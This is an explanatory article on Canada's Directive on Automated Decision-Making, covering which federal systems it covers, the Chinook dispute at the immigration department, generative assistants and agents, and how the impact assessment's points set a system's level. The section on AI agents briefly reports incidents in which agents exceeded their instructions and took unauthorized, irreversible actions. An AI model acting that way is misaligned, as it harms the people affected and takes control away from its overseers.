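# Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making: impact levels, safeguards and their effect on irreversible decisions

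## What is the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and why was it written?

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets the Canadian federal government's rules for departments that use software to make, or help make, decisions about people and businesses. It took effect in April 2019 and was last amended on 24 June 2025. Before a department uses such a system, it must complete a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements for outside review, staff training, human involvement, explanation and senior approval.

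The directive applies to decisions such as whether to grant a visitor visa. At Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, the federal immigration department, software often handles an application first. Mangat (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Immigration Practice*, describes systems that sort applications, flag risk and approve some applications before an officer has looked at them. Applicants whose files the software flags will probably face closer scrutiny than those whose files it treats as simple, and neither group sees the sorting.

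The Directive applies from that sorting step onward, even though an officer signs the final decision. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which administers the Directive, lists triage by machine-defined complexity among the uses covered. Before the immigration department starts using such a triage system, the assistant deputy minister responsible for the program must complete the AIA, publish the result and meet the requirements for the resulting level. Once the system is running, the department must explain decisions, in more or less detail depending on the level, and tell applicants how they can challenge a refusal. Software that only applied a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age set by regulation, would fall outside the Directive.

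### Administrative decisions and fairness

The visa refusal is an administrative decision, meaning one that an authorized official makes under a statute or Crown prerogative (the executive's residual powers) and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Other examples are approving a benefit, appointing someone to a public service job, authorizing a drug for sale and opening an investigation into a person's conduct. Many other government decisions do not directly affect any particular person's rights.

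Canadian law expects officials who make administrative decisions to follow a fair procedure. People should have notice, know the case they have to meet and get a chance to answer it, and the decision-maker should be unbiased. The April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines this procedural fairness as a sliding scale, with requirements that increase with the significance of the decision and its effect on the person. The Directive's four impact levels work in much the same way, but the department grades a whole system before launch and again in later updates, while a court would look at an individual decision after an official has made it.

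Software makes fairness harder to check. In *Fair Process*, a law thesis on automation in Canadian immigration, Tao (2025) argues that courts have struggled to review immigration decisions because they do not understand how automated tools have changed the decision-making process. A refusal letter can give an officer's reasons without mentioning that a model had already sorted the file into a particular group. If the sorting was skewed, the applicant and the judge would have little evidence of it.

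Fairness is only part of the Directive's purpose. Its stated objective is to reduce risks to clients, federal institutions and Canadian society, and to produce decisions that are more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable. According to the preamble, the government increasingly wants to use artificial intelligence in administrative decisions, so the drafters were setting conditions for automation they expected to go ahead.

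### An internal rule, not a statute

The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets management rules for federal departments under the Financial Administration Act. Its Policy on Service and Digital sets out general duties for how departments run services and technology. The Directive sits beneath that policy, has the same legal authority, and sets detailed requirements for automated decision-making.

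The Directive is mandatory for the roughly 97 institutions it covers. But Parliament never voted on it, and the Treasury Board can rewrite it without Parliament's approval. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask an internal government body, the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, for an exception. The penalties are also internal. Under the 2023 text, a breach could lead to any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and that the Treasury Board considers appropriate. That text gives a refused applicant no remedy for the breach itself, and whether a court can provide one is a separate question.

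Lawyers call rules of this type soft law. Tao describes the Directive as a mandatory policy instrument but reports that several scholars consider it largely unenforceable. The Canadian Bar Association's immigration section takes a similar view. In its letter *Artificial Intelligence and automated decision-making in Immigration Law*, the section praised the Treasury Board's efforts but called for urgent amendments to put rules on automation into the immigration statute and its regulations.

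No general AI statute backs the Directive either. Bill C-27, which contained a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, reports that the government confirmed in June 2026 that it would not table a successor. According to Tao, the Directive and its questionnaire are the only external regulation of automated decision systems in immigration.

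### The four impact levels

The 2023 text describes each level by the likely size of a decision's impact, how long that impact lasts, and whether it is reversible.

| Level | Likely impact | Reversibility and duration |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | Reversible and brief |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term |
| III | High | Can be difficult to reverse, and ongoing |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

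"Impact" covers the rights, health, well-being and economic interests of people and communities, and the sustainability of ecosystems. The 2025 amendments kept the four impact levels. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official page for the questionnaire as of October 2025, the levels still range from little to no impact up to very high impact, and still depend partly on how reversible the effects are and how long they last.

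According to the 2023 text, decisions at a given level will "often" lead to the impacts in the right-hand column, so the column describes typical cases and does not set a test. The total score on the questionnaire determines the level, and reversibility is one of many subjects the questionnaire covers. A system can therefore make irreversible decisions and still score below Level IV if its answers on other subjects carry few points.

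### Origins, 2015 to 2020

Immigration was an early source of concern, partly because immigration law had so few rules on automated decisions. In 2015 Parliament passed an omnibus budget bill that added section 186.1 to the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act. The section lets the minister or an officer use an automated system to make a decision or determination, but sets no conditions on testing, explanation or human involvement. Tao points out that Parliament passed it well before the department built its machine-learning tools, that no regulations followed, and that it is debatable whether the wording covers such tools.

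In 2018 Petra Molnar and Lex Gill published a critical report on automated decisions in Canada's immigration and refugee system. The Directive was already taking shape by then, and the government wiki page for the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists a "Draft 1.0" from the same year. The drafting was unusually open for an internal management rule. Tao cites the law professor Teresa Scassa, who described feedback from experts around the world in data science, privacy, human rights and customer service, but acknowledged that the consultation was not fully inclusive. The Secretariat also developed the questionnaire in the open, and anyone may reuse it under an open licence.

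The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments until 1 April 2020 to comply, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an archived copy of the 2023 text. The Directive covers systems that a department developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and older systems only if the department significantly modifies them.

### The reviews of 2021 to 2023

The Secretariat reviews the Directive periodically because the technology keeps changing. According to GCWiki, the federal government's wiki, the reviews are meant to adapt the Directive to current trends and gradually refine its wording. They are not meant to be exhaustive.

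The first review produced the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), published that March. It made mostly minor changes, clarifying requirements, updating references to other policies, and somewhat strengthening the provisions on transparency and quality assurance. The second review, in 2021 and 2022, led to guidelines for interpreting the existing requirements.

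The third review changed much more. Its amendments took effect on 25 April 2023, and Catherine Luelo, then the government's chief information officer, summarized them for departments in the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). They extended the Directive to internal services, including software used in hiring, performance management or the security screening of employees. Tao still describes internal tools as exempt, but that has been wrong since 2023 for tools used in decisions about employees. The amendments also required departments to publish the AIA before launch, along with the peer review or a summary of it. An outsider who reads the assessment then can object while the department has time to change the system.

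The same amendments strengthened the rules on bias testing, data governance and explanation. They added questions to the AIA about the reasons for automating and the effects on people with disabilities. They also set the review cycle at two years.

Departments had until 25 October 2023 to adjust systems developed or bought from 25 April 2023 onward. They had until 25 April 2024 to make existing systems meet five requirements, covering explanations, bias testing, data governance, peer review and Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for assessing how a measure affects different groups of people.

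### The June 2025 amendments

The fourth review began in the summer of 2024. That November the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat put its proposals out for comment in a slide deck, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), and took responses until 8 January 2025. Its companion document, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), set the proposed wording beside the 2023 text. The amended Directive followed on 24 June 2025. It differs from the draft in places, including the clause numbers, so the draft is a poor guide to current obligations unless a later source confirms it.

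Several of the changes do have that confirmation, mostly from the October 2025 questionnaire page of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat:

- Departments must now approve their AIA, as well as review and update it, on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The 2023 text required only the review and the update.
- The final results go on the Open Government Portal, the government's public data site. The earlier wording allowed "Government of Canada websites" more generally.
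- The questionnaire is longer. It had 51 risk questions and 34 questions about mitigation at the time of the consultation, and it now has 65 and 41. Among the additions is a question on how well the system performs for clients with different identity factors.
- The impact level now takes in the context in which the system operates and the risk attached to its data, as the Secretariat had proposed.

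The update also seems to include monitoring for effects on human rights. This was in the November draft, and IAB Canada, a digital advertising association, lists it among the key elements of the new text in its *Policy Summer Reading List*, published the week of the update.

Other proposals are harder to trace. Under a new clause 6.5.2, the draft would have required the assistant deputy minister to approve a summary of how the system complies with the Directive and send it to the Secretariat before launch. The adopted text has a reporting requirement with that number, while the 2023 version had only 6.5.1. This suggests that the proposal survived in some form, but it doesn't show how closely the final wording follows the draft. The Secretariat also wanted to abolish the duty to release government-owned source code, which used to be in clause 6.2.6. That clause now deals with access to proprietary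 systems, as it did in the draft.

The Secretariat planned to delete the requirement for business continuity plans, saying that security policy already covered them, but this proposal appears to have failed. In the 2023 text, three clauses, including the one on business continuity, came between the clauses on Gender-based Analysis Plus and legal advice. The draft cut the three to two. In the adopted text, the clauses on Gender-based Analysis Plus and legal advice are numbered 6.3.8 and 6.3.12, which leaves room for three between them again. The requirement probably stayed, although a new clause could have taken its place.

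In the consultation, the Secretariat also suggested banning some uses outright, such as emotion recognition, social scoring and police action based solely on a predicted crime score. It proposed to put these bans in the Policy on Service and Digital and a separate Directive on Service and Digital, rather than in this Directive. The scope guide, as updated on the day of the amendments, doesn't list any forbidden uses. The Directive still sets conditions for each system according to its impact level.

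Systems already running in June 2025 probably had until 24 June 2026 to comply with the amended Directive. Etemad gives that deadline for systems developed or procured before 24 June 2025, and a year's grace would match what existing systems got in 2023. However, Etemad cites the questionnaire page for the date, and the October 2025 version of that page gives only a different deadline, which let departments use the old questionnaire until 31 December 2025. If Etemad is right, every system within the Directive's scope should by now meet the 2025 requirements.

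## Which automated systems must comply, and which fall outside?

The Directive applies only to a system that meets five tests:

1. A covered department uses it.
2. The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since then.
3. It makes or supports an administrative decision.
4. It replaces or assists human judgment.
5. It is in production, so its output affects real clients.

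The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explains the tests in its scope guide. Failing a single test is enough to take a system outside.

None of the tests depends on whether the software uses AI, so a simple formula that scores applicants can fall within the Directive. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a 2022 report by the Secretariat's policy staff, explain that the government meant to regulate the automation of one type of decision, whatever the technology. An AI model that summarizes the news for staff falls outside the Directive. Mabkhout notes in *Directive* (2026), an entry for a dictionary of legal norms, that the government's public AI register lists more than 400 systems and that the Directive doesn't necessarily apply to all of them.

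### Use by a covered department

The directive uses the definition of "department" in section 2 of the Financial Administration Act, which includes the organizations listed in three of the Act's schedules. This definition covers about 97 institutions. The directive does not apply to provinces, cities or private companies, but a department that uses a system bought from a company must still comply.

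Some federal bodies fall outside the directive because of their founding statutes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat names two: the Canada Revenue Agency and the Invest in Canada Hub, which promotes foreign investment. The revenue agency's exclusion matters much more, because the agency assesses the taxes of nearly every adult in the country.

The Canadian Armed Forces fall outside the Directive for a different reason. They don't meet the Act's definition of a department, but National Defence, the civilian department that supports them, does. Reevely (2021), in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*, reported that National Defence had moved to use two AI services to help find job applicants for a diversity campaign. The Directive didn't cover internal hiring at the time, but a similar purchase by National Defence today would need an assessment if the software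 filtered candidates.

The rules for agents of Parliament have probably changed too. These officers, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner, answer to Parliament and not to a minister. The 2023 text excluded seven of their offices by name. In the 2024 consultation, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed deleting that exclusion, and the current scope guide doesn't list agents of Parliament among the excluded institutions. If the Directive now covers them, they may still have little outside supervision. The Secretariat's *Directive on Service and Digital* (2025), a companion rule on managing technology, makes the heads of these offices solely responsible for ensuring their own compliance, and the same arrangement may apply here.

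According to Mabkhout, clause 8.2 of the 2025 text encourages excluded bodies to follow the rules as good practice. The 2023 text let agencies and Crown corporations (government-owned companies) sign agreements with the Secretariat to adopt the requirements.

### Development or purchase after 1 April 2020

A change to an older system is a significant modification if it alters the system's scope or functionality in a way that could affect the decision. From then on the department must treat the system as new. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives examples of changes that count:

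- upgrading the system's analytical capabilities or functioning
- changing which clients it affects
- using it to deliver a related service
- using it for a different service, including by giving it to another department

Regular maintenance, security patches and moving an unchanged system to the cloud don't count. Retraining a model doesn't count either, unless it significantly affects the model's analytical capabilities or functioning.

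When a department significantly modifies a system that is already covered, it must complete a new AIA to find out whether stricter requirements now apply. It may also have to update its privacy and security assessments, legal advice and Gender-based Analysis Plus. Only a new AIA can change the impact level, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire page, updated in May 2026.

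Exempting routine retraining makes some sense because most answers in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) remain true afterward, and because requiring a full reassessment each time would give departments a reason to leave models out of date. For example, if the immigration department retrains a visitor visa model every year on more recent files, the model still sorts the same kind of applications for the same officers. Extending it to study permits, however, would change the affected population and might change the consequences of an error.

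The exemption has a weakness because retraining can change which people a model flags even when its purpose and design stay the same. The guide gives no measure of significance, such as a change in error rates for a particular group, so the department must judge for itself. The remaining protection comes from duties that apply whether or not a system is modified. Departments must monitor outcomes and review the AIA on a schedule, and the AIA includes a question about whether the algorithm will keep learning while in use. Monitoring should reveal when a retrained model starts treating people differently, but a department that does it badly could miss the change until the next scheduled review.

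### A part in an administrative decision

A system can meet this test at any point in the decision-making process. In full automation, the system makes a decision about a client on its own. Partial automation is much broader and includes making an intermediate decision, recommending an outcome, or giving an officer a score, summary or other information while the officer is deciding.

The affected person can be a Canadian, a foreigner applying from abroad or a federal employee. Businesses count as clients too.

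Officials once read the scope more narrowly. In a draft internal review from March 2021, which Reevely obtained, they concluded that the Directive wouldn't have covered Clearview AI's face-matching tool, which Canadian police had used until its use became public and privacy advocates objected. They reasoned that the tool itself made no decisions. That reasoning no longer holds under the current guide. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now lists facial recognition that singles people out for extra scrutiny as a covered use, and it counts opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. A covered federal police force that used such a tool to choose whom to investigate would probably have to comply.

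The draft review also raised concerns about algorithms that guide police patrol plans, but it is harder to tell whether the directive covers them. Sending more officers to one neighbourhood can seriously affect the people who live there, but the software doesn't assess any one of them as a client, and a patrol plan may not count as an administrative decision.

Research, program evaluation and brainstorming don't meet this test. The Secretariat refers departments with doubtful cases to their own legal services and suggests voluntary compliance for systems outside the scope, such as those that support policy decisions.

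### Replacing or assisting judgment

Even a very simple program can meet this test, because the test depends on the source of the program's rules. Software replaces or assists judgment if it applies criteria that officials drew up from their experience and discretion, or that a machine derived from data. Software that only carries out clear criteria already set by a law or regulation falls outside the directive, as do automated calculations.

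The table pairs some of the guide's examples.

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Sorting applications by complexity, using machine-defined criteria | Sorting applications by fixed legal rules, such as age or province of residence |
| Summarizing a client's information for an officer who determines eligibility | Summarizing an unclassified news article for a team |
| A chatbot that recommends a course of action to an officer | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
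| Estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | Calculating a cost from published prices and formulas |
| Screening résumés to choose candidates for interview | Filtering spam email |

A spam filter falls outside the directive because no client's legal rights depend on it, even if it uses sophisticated machine learning. A program that rejects applicants under 18 does affect people's rights, but it also falls outside the directive if the regulation sets that age, because applying the rule requires no judgment.

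Legal criteria are often less clear than an age limit. Suppose a benefit is open to anyone who "ordinarily resides" in Canada. An official would have to weigh facts such as the person's home, family and absences. If programmers turned the phrase into a fixed number of days, the software would be replacing that judgment and would need to comply, even though it would look like a plain calculation. A department could easily miss this, since its staff may have applied the same rule of thumb for so long that they think of it as the law.

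### In production

A system is in production once it affects real clients. Pilots, including beta tests, count if their output contributes to decisions about even some clients, so calling a small launch an experiment doesn't exempt it from the Directive.

Systems that run on sample data, or in a laboratory whose results nobody uses in real decisions, fall outside the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat excluded them so that the requirements wouldn't burden researchers or discourage exploration. The exclusion covers only a system's early life, and a department that plans to launch one must prepare for compliance during development. The Secretariat advises departments to test their measures for reducing risk as well as the software's accuracy and security. Privacy, security and information management rules still apply to experiments.

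### National security systems and individual exceptions

National security systems have a separate exclusion under the Policy on Service and Digital. These systems vary widely in purpose, risk and secrecy, and the Secretariat describes its approach to them as still evolving. It asks departments that use them in administrative decisions to meet every requirement except those that could reasonably be expected to injure national security. A department might withhold some information about how a system works but still test it for bias and monitor its results. It might also publish an AIA, since the questionnaire is designed to avoid releasing sensitive information. A department that ignored this advice would not be breaching the Directive, because the exclusion covers the whole system.

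Individual exceptions concern particular requirements and don't release a system from the Directive as a whole. The procedure has three steps:

1. The department identifies each requirement that it cannot meet and writes a rationale.
2. The assistant deputy minister responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer approve the request.
3. The department sends it to the Government of Canada Enterprise Architecture Review Board.

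The scope guide cites clause numbers for this procedure that no longer match the companion directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's October 2025 text of that directive puts exceptions under clause 4.3.2.3 and requires the department's architecture review board, if there is one, to assess a proposal before it goes to the government-wide board.

The board is an odd body to decide questions of fairness, because it reviews digital projects against the government's enterprise architecture framework, which covers business, information, applications, technology and security. A request to skip an explanation or a peer review raises a different kind of question, since the people affected bear most of the consequences. The guide sets no separate standard for such requests and includes no step for telling the public about a request or its outcome.

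### The dispute over Chinook

Chinook is a tool that the immigration department built in Microsoft Excel and uses to process applications for temporary residence, such as visitor visas. It shows in a single view the information that an officer would otherwise have to find on several screens of the main case management system. The department measured the tool's performance in a sample of overseas offices in December 2020 and found efficiency gains of 18 to 30 per cent.

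In *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for the House of Commons immigration committee, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) argues that Chinook differs from its automated systems because the tool uses no AI or advanced analytics and contains no decision-making algorithm. According to the department, Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions, and an officer still reviews the application and supplies the reasons. It says its advanced analytics systems run separately from Chinook and that it reviews those systems against the Directive.

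Others wanted more scrutiny. The committee made recommendations in two reports, and in response the department began an AIA and a Gender-based Analysis Plus for Chinook. The Federal Court also linked the tool to AI in several decisions, which evidently frustrated the department. The Court has since held that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant to whether a decision was reasonable, but that doesn't settle whether the Directive applies.

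Under the current scope guide, a system can be covered without using AI, and even when an officer makes the final decision, so two of the department's arguments are weak. Its better argument is that Chinook only changes how information looks on the screen. The guide covers software that presents information from multiple sources to an officer, such as data matching, but the department says Chinook displays records from one existing system. If that were all Chinook did, it would be close to a more convenient screen layout.

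But Chinook also has a module for "indicators", in which officers enter trends and risk factors the department has detected, so that the tool can draw other officers' attention to them. Some keywords are favourable and mark applications that may need faster processing, such as those from people travelling to a wedding or conference. The guide covers software that relies on criteria people have developed from experience and judgment, so it does little to help the department's case to stress that officers write the indicators and Chinook doesn't create them. An officer may well read a file differently if it has a warning attached.

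Outsiders also have difficulty telling how much difference the indicators make. The department withholds keywords connected to investigative techniques and risk profiles, saying their release could encourage fraud. It doesn't keep overall statistics on their use, although an indicator on an individual application should appear in the applicant's case notes.

The indicator module therefore probably assists judgment in the guide's sense, while the basic display may not. Chinook's age could still exempt it. If the department developed the tool before April 2020, the Directive would apply only after a significant modification. The department has been moving Chinook from Excel to the cloud. Moving it unchanged wouldn't count as a significant modification, but adding analytical functions would. The AIA might have clarified all this, but the February 2024 briefing still gave fall 2023 as its expected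 completion date.

### Generative assistants and AI agents

Whether the Directive covers a generative assistant, such as a chatbot that drafts and summarizes text, depends on how someone uses it. The guide lists generative AI among the technologies that an automated decision system might use. The Directive applies when an officer asks an assistant to summarize an applicant's file before deciding on eligibility, but not when a colleague uses the same assistant to summarize a news story.

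The Directive expects an assistant deputy minister to assess a system before launch, which works well enough for a visa triage model with a budget and a launch date. But if a department gives thousands of employees a general assistant for office work, some may start using it on client files. The assistant would then be supporting administrative decisions, even though nobody launched it as a decision system. The department has to control such use through its own rules or technical restrictions.

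Other guidance fills part of the gap. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*, a page that collects federal AI guidance, includes advice on using generative AI in daily work and a notice on configuring Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) tells departments to consult both the Directive and the generative AI guide before adopting AI. It also suggests that departments with limited technical capacity try free and low-cost generative tools while they train their staff. If the output of such an experiment helped decide a real person's case, the tool would be in production.

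AI agents are harder to classify under the five tests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. The scope guide doesn't mention agents, but some cases are still clear under its tests. An agent that refused a permit would be making an administrative decision. An agent that closed an application because a document was missing would also be making one if the applicant lost a chance at a benefit and the agent had to judge whether the document was adequate. An agent that only checked that every mandatory field was filled in would be doing clerical work.

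Many actions an agent can take, such as deleting records, emailing the wrong person or shutting down a server, aren't decisions about clients. Some can't be undone, and Blycha and colleagues refer to published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took unauthorized, irreversible actions. If an AI agent used by the federal government did this while maintaining a database, the Directive would apply only if the agent was also making or supporting administrative decisions, even though erasing someone's immigration record might harm them as much as refusing their application.

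Such a project could still face some central review. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's companion directive, departmental chief information officers must take proposals that involve emerging technologies to the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, whether or not the project meets the Directive's five tests. But an architecture review doesn't replace an AIA, which assesses the effects on people's rights and how reversible those effects are.

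For agents that the Directive covers, the modification rule may matter most. Giving an agent access to a new tool, such as the power to issue payments, would change its functionality and should trigger a new assessment. It is less clear whether an update to the underlying model would do the same. A vendor may describe the update as maintenance even though it makes the agent much more capable, and the department may have little notice. Under the guide's wording, a significant gain in analytical capability should count as a modification whatever the vendor calls it.

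### Hard-to-reverse decisions that remain outside

None of the five tests depends on whether a decision can be reversed, so permanent consequences can't bring a system within the Directive's scope. Reversibility affects a system's score in the AIA, which a department begins only after concluding that the Directive applies.

Some exclusions therefore leave out decisions with serious consequences. A tax assessment can be appealed, but a business that closes while waiting for the result may not reopen. The Armed Forces aren't covered, although military action can be impossible to reverse. Policy choices can also be lasting. If a department used a model to decide which regional offices to close, the closures could affect thousands of people without being an administrative decision about any of them.

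The exclusion for fixed legal rules is easier to defend, since legislators or regulators have already made the choice and anyone can read the rule. But software can apply a clear rule to bad data. A wrong birth date could cut off someone's benefit, and if the software were excluded, the Directive's requirements for testing, notice and explanation wouldn't apply. The person would have to rely on the benefit program's own appeal process and on general law.

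The gap for older systems should shrink as departments replace or upgrade their software. But the guide sets no date by which an unmodified system must comply, so a department could keep using a risk-scoring tool from 2019 indefinitely without completing an AIA.

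## How does the impact assessment turn answers into a level?

Many of the multiple-choice answers in the AIA carry a fixed number of points. The online tool adds them up, and the total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the other 41 questions cover mitigation, the measures a department takes to manage that risk.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat groups the risk questions into six areas. The last column of the table shows how a hypothetical system that picks out benefit claims for an officer to investigate might score.

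| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 33 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 96 |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), from the spring before the amendments, gives the questions' wording but not their point values. The project area includes public scrutiny, frequent litigation and service to disadvantaged groups. The system area covers who built the software and whether the department could manage without it during a long outage. The algorithm area covers details of the model, including whether it is a trade secret or hard to explain. The impact area covers what the decision could do to people, and the data area covers personal information, security classification,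 bias and the number of sources.

The data area carries the most points, slightly more than the impact area. A system can therefore score many points for the information it handles, even if its decisions matter little.

The decision area has one scored question, where the department ticks every category that applies, such as health, employment or licensing. There are eight boxes and eight points, so each box is probably worth one. If so, a system that decides on commercial fishing licences gets the same point as one that decides on immigration, and any difference in the stakes has to be scored elsewhere in the assessment.

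Officials use their judgment to set the weights. For *AI Governance on the Ground*, a World Privacy Forum article, Kaye (2024) interviewed two members of the Secretariat team that oversees the AIA. Kaye reported that the team sets a question's points by its significance relative to the other questions. The use of personal data, for instance, adds points. The weights are also public, in the tool's open source code. According to the Government of Canada's guide, every scored answer has a label ending in its weight, so a "Yes" labelled "item1-3" adds three points.

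Raw scores from different versions of the questionnaire aren't comparable, because the Secretariat has added questions and adjusted the scoring. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used version 0.9.1, reports a raw score of 27 and Level II for a model that sorts old employment insurance claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* reports a score of 30 but Level I for another employment insurance model, apparently under a later version.

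### From points to a level

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add the points for the risk questions. This is the raw impact score.
2. Add the points for the mitigation questions. This is the mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, subtract 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise leave the raw score alone. The result is the current score.
4. Express the current score as a percentage of 169 and find the band it falls in.

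The October 2025 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page gives a maximum mitigation score of 75, with 10 points for consultations and 65 for other measures, so the 80% threshold is 60 points. The May 2026 update seems to have raised the maximum to 77, which would move the threshold to 62.

The invented system has a raw score of 96, which is 56.8% of 169 and falls in Level III. Suppose its department earns 59 mitigation points. That is below the threshold whichever maximum is used, so the current score stays at 96 and the system remains at Level III. With 63 points, the department gets the deduction, and the current score drops to 81.6, or 48.3%. This puts the system in Level II, where the requirements on human decision-making and senior approval are looser.

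The next table translates the percentage bands into the lowest whole raw score that clearly reaches each level.

| Level | Percentage band | Lowest raw score without the deduction | Lowest raw score with the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0 to 25 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 26 to 50 | 44 | 52 |
| III | 51 to 75 | 87 | 102 |
| IV | 76 to 100 | 129 | 152 |

With the deduction, a system reaches Level IV only if its raw score is 152 or more, about 90% of the available risk points. A system with a raw score from 129 to 151 would be at Level IV without the deduction but can drop to Level III with it, though at 151 this depends on rounding. The deduction cannot lower a system by two levels.

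Even without the deduction, a system must show risk in many areas to reach Level IV. A system that scored nothing for data and the maximum everywhere else would have 114 points, or 67.5%, and would be at Level III. A system with no impact points could score at most 117, so it also could not go above Level III.

There are small gaps between the published bands. The Secretariat's page doesn't explain how the tool rounds scores that fall in them, and neither does the guide to the source code, which covers the weights. A raw score of 85, for example, is 50.3%. Ordinary rounding would make that 50% and Level II, but if the tool puts anything above 50% in the next band, the system is at Level III. Without the deduction, this matters only for raw scores of 43, 85, 86, 127 and 128, and a department with one of those scores will see its level on the results page.

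### What earns the deduction

The mitigation questions cover consultations, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department might earn points for testing its data for bias, keeping an audit trail of each recommendation, giving clients a way to challenge decisions, or completing a privacy impact assessment. Under version 0.9.1, most of these measures were worth one or two points each.

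Reaching 80% takes work because a department can miss only 15 of 75 points, and some points are for steps it may be reluctant to take, such as publishing its bias-testing process or putting the system's data on the Open Government Portal. Earning points for precautions also gives a project team a reason to plan them early, when they are cheaper.

But the deduction isn't tied to the risk that made the score high. Suppose the invented system's main danger is that it keeps sending investigators after honest people in one community. Its department could miss some of the points for consulting those people and make up for them with points for change logs, version records and security measures. The tool would then take 15% off the entire raw score, including the points for harm to people's rights.

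Departments also earn some of the points for doing what they are already required to do. The Secretariat lists monitoring outcomes and offering recourse among the requirements that apply at every level, and both appear in the mitigation questions. This isn't strictly double counting, since recourse makes a system less dangerous, but the deduction is a weaker sign of extra effort than it may appear.

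The threshold is also abrupt, because a department with half the mitigation points gets the same deduction as one with none. A sliding deduction would reward each added safeguard and remove the jump at 80%, but it would be harder to explain.

### How much irreversibility counts

Two questions in the impact area are about permanence. One is whether the effects of a decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. The other is how long they could last, from "brief" through months and years to "perpetual".

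The 2025 text doesn't list the points for these answers, but Employment and Social Development Canada's results from version 0.9.1 show that "reversible" and "brief" each added one point. The lowest answer to each of the other four-step impact questions in that assessment also added one. The four steps are therefore probably worth one, two, three and four points. The calculations below assume that this scale still applies.

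On that assumption, changing an answer from "reversible" to "irreversible" adds three points, or 1.8% of the maximum. Also changing the duration from "brief" to "perpetual" brings the increase to six points, or 3.6%. Each level covers about 42 points, so an irreversible effect can raise a system's level by itself only if the system was already within a few points of the boundary. A system with 84 points (49.7%, Level II) would rise to 87 (51.5%, Level III). A system with 60 points would stay at Level II even if its effects were irreversible and perpetual.

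Other answers would usually change too. A decision that permanently separates a family also seriously affects rights and well-being, which the assessment covers in separate questions. The 2025 text has eight four-step questions in the impact area, including those on reversibility and duration. Moving all eight from the mildest answer to the most severe would add 24 points, which is still only a little over half a band.

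Regardless of the assumed weights, the worst possible consequences alone can't raise a system above Level II, the second of the four levels. A system that scored all 52 points in the impact area and none elsewhere would have a score of 30.8%, which is within Level II. No real system would score like that, since any project gets some points for its data and technology.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat previously described reversibility and expected duration on its page as the criteria that distinguish the levels. It now lists them as two of several factors, which more accurately describes how the level is calculated.

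Ordinary facts about a system's data could add more to the score than the permanence of a decision's effects. In the version 0.9.1 assessment, using personal information added four points and drawing data from several sources added another four, each more than the three points that separate "reversible" from "irreversible". Of the 27 points in that assessment, 14 came from data and two from reversibility and duration combined.

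The mitigation side gives little credit for making a decision easier to undo. The closest question is whether clients have a way to challenge the decision. No question covers delaying a decision's effects until the person can respond, or restoring the person's earlier position after a mistake. Version 0.9.1 gave two points if a human could override the system's decisions. The 2025 text no longer includes that question, though it still includes one about logging overrides.

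The Secretariat could fix the low weight with a floor, so that any system with irreversible effects started at Level III, say, whatever its total. But reversibility is a matter of degree. A visitor who misses a funeral because of a wrongly refused visa can apply again, but can't attend the funeral. If assessors counted such losses as irreversible, a floor would put a great many systems at Level III. If they wanted to avoid Level III, they could choose "difficult to reverse" instead. A sum of points is less sensitive to any one such choice, which is an argument for the present method, but it also means that the most serious answer can have little effect on a total that includes 64 others.

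### Departments score themselves

The department that wants to use a system also fills in its AIA. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to consult legal services, and recommends that they use a team with expertise in several fields and involve their privacy office and specialists in Gender-based Analysis Plus. Departments should also be ready to produce documentary evidence on request. The Secretariat's AIA team offers help through monthly virtual meetings and feedback on drafts, but Kaye reports that departments don't have to work with it.

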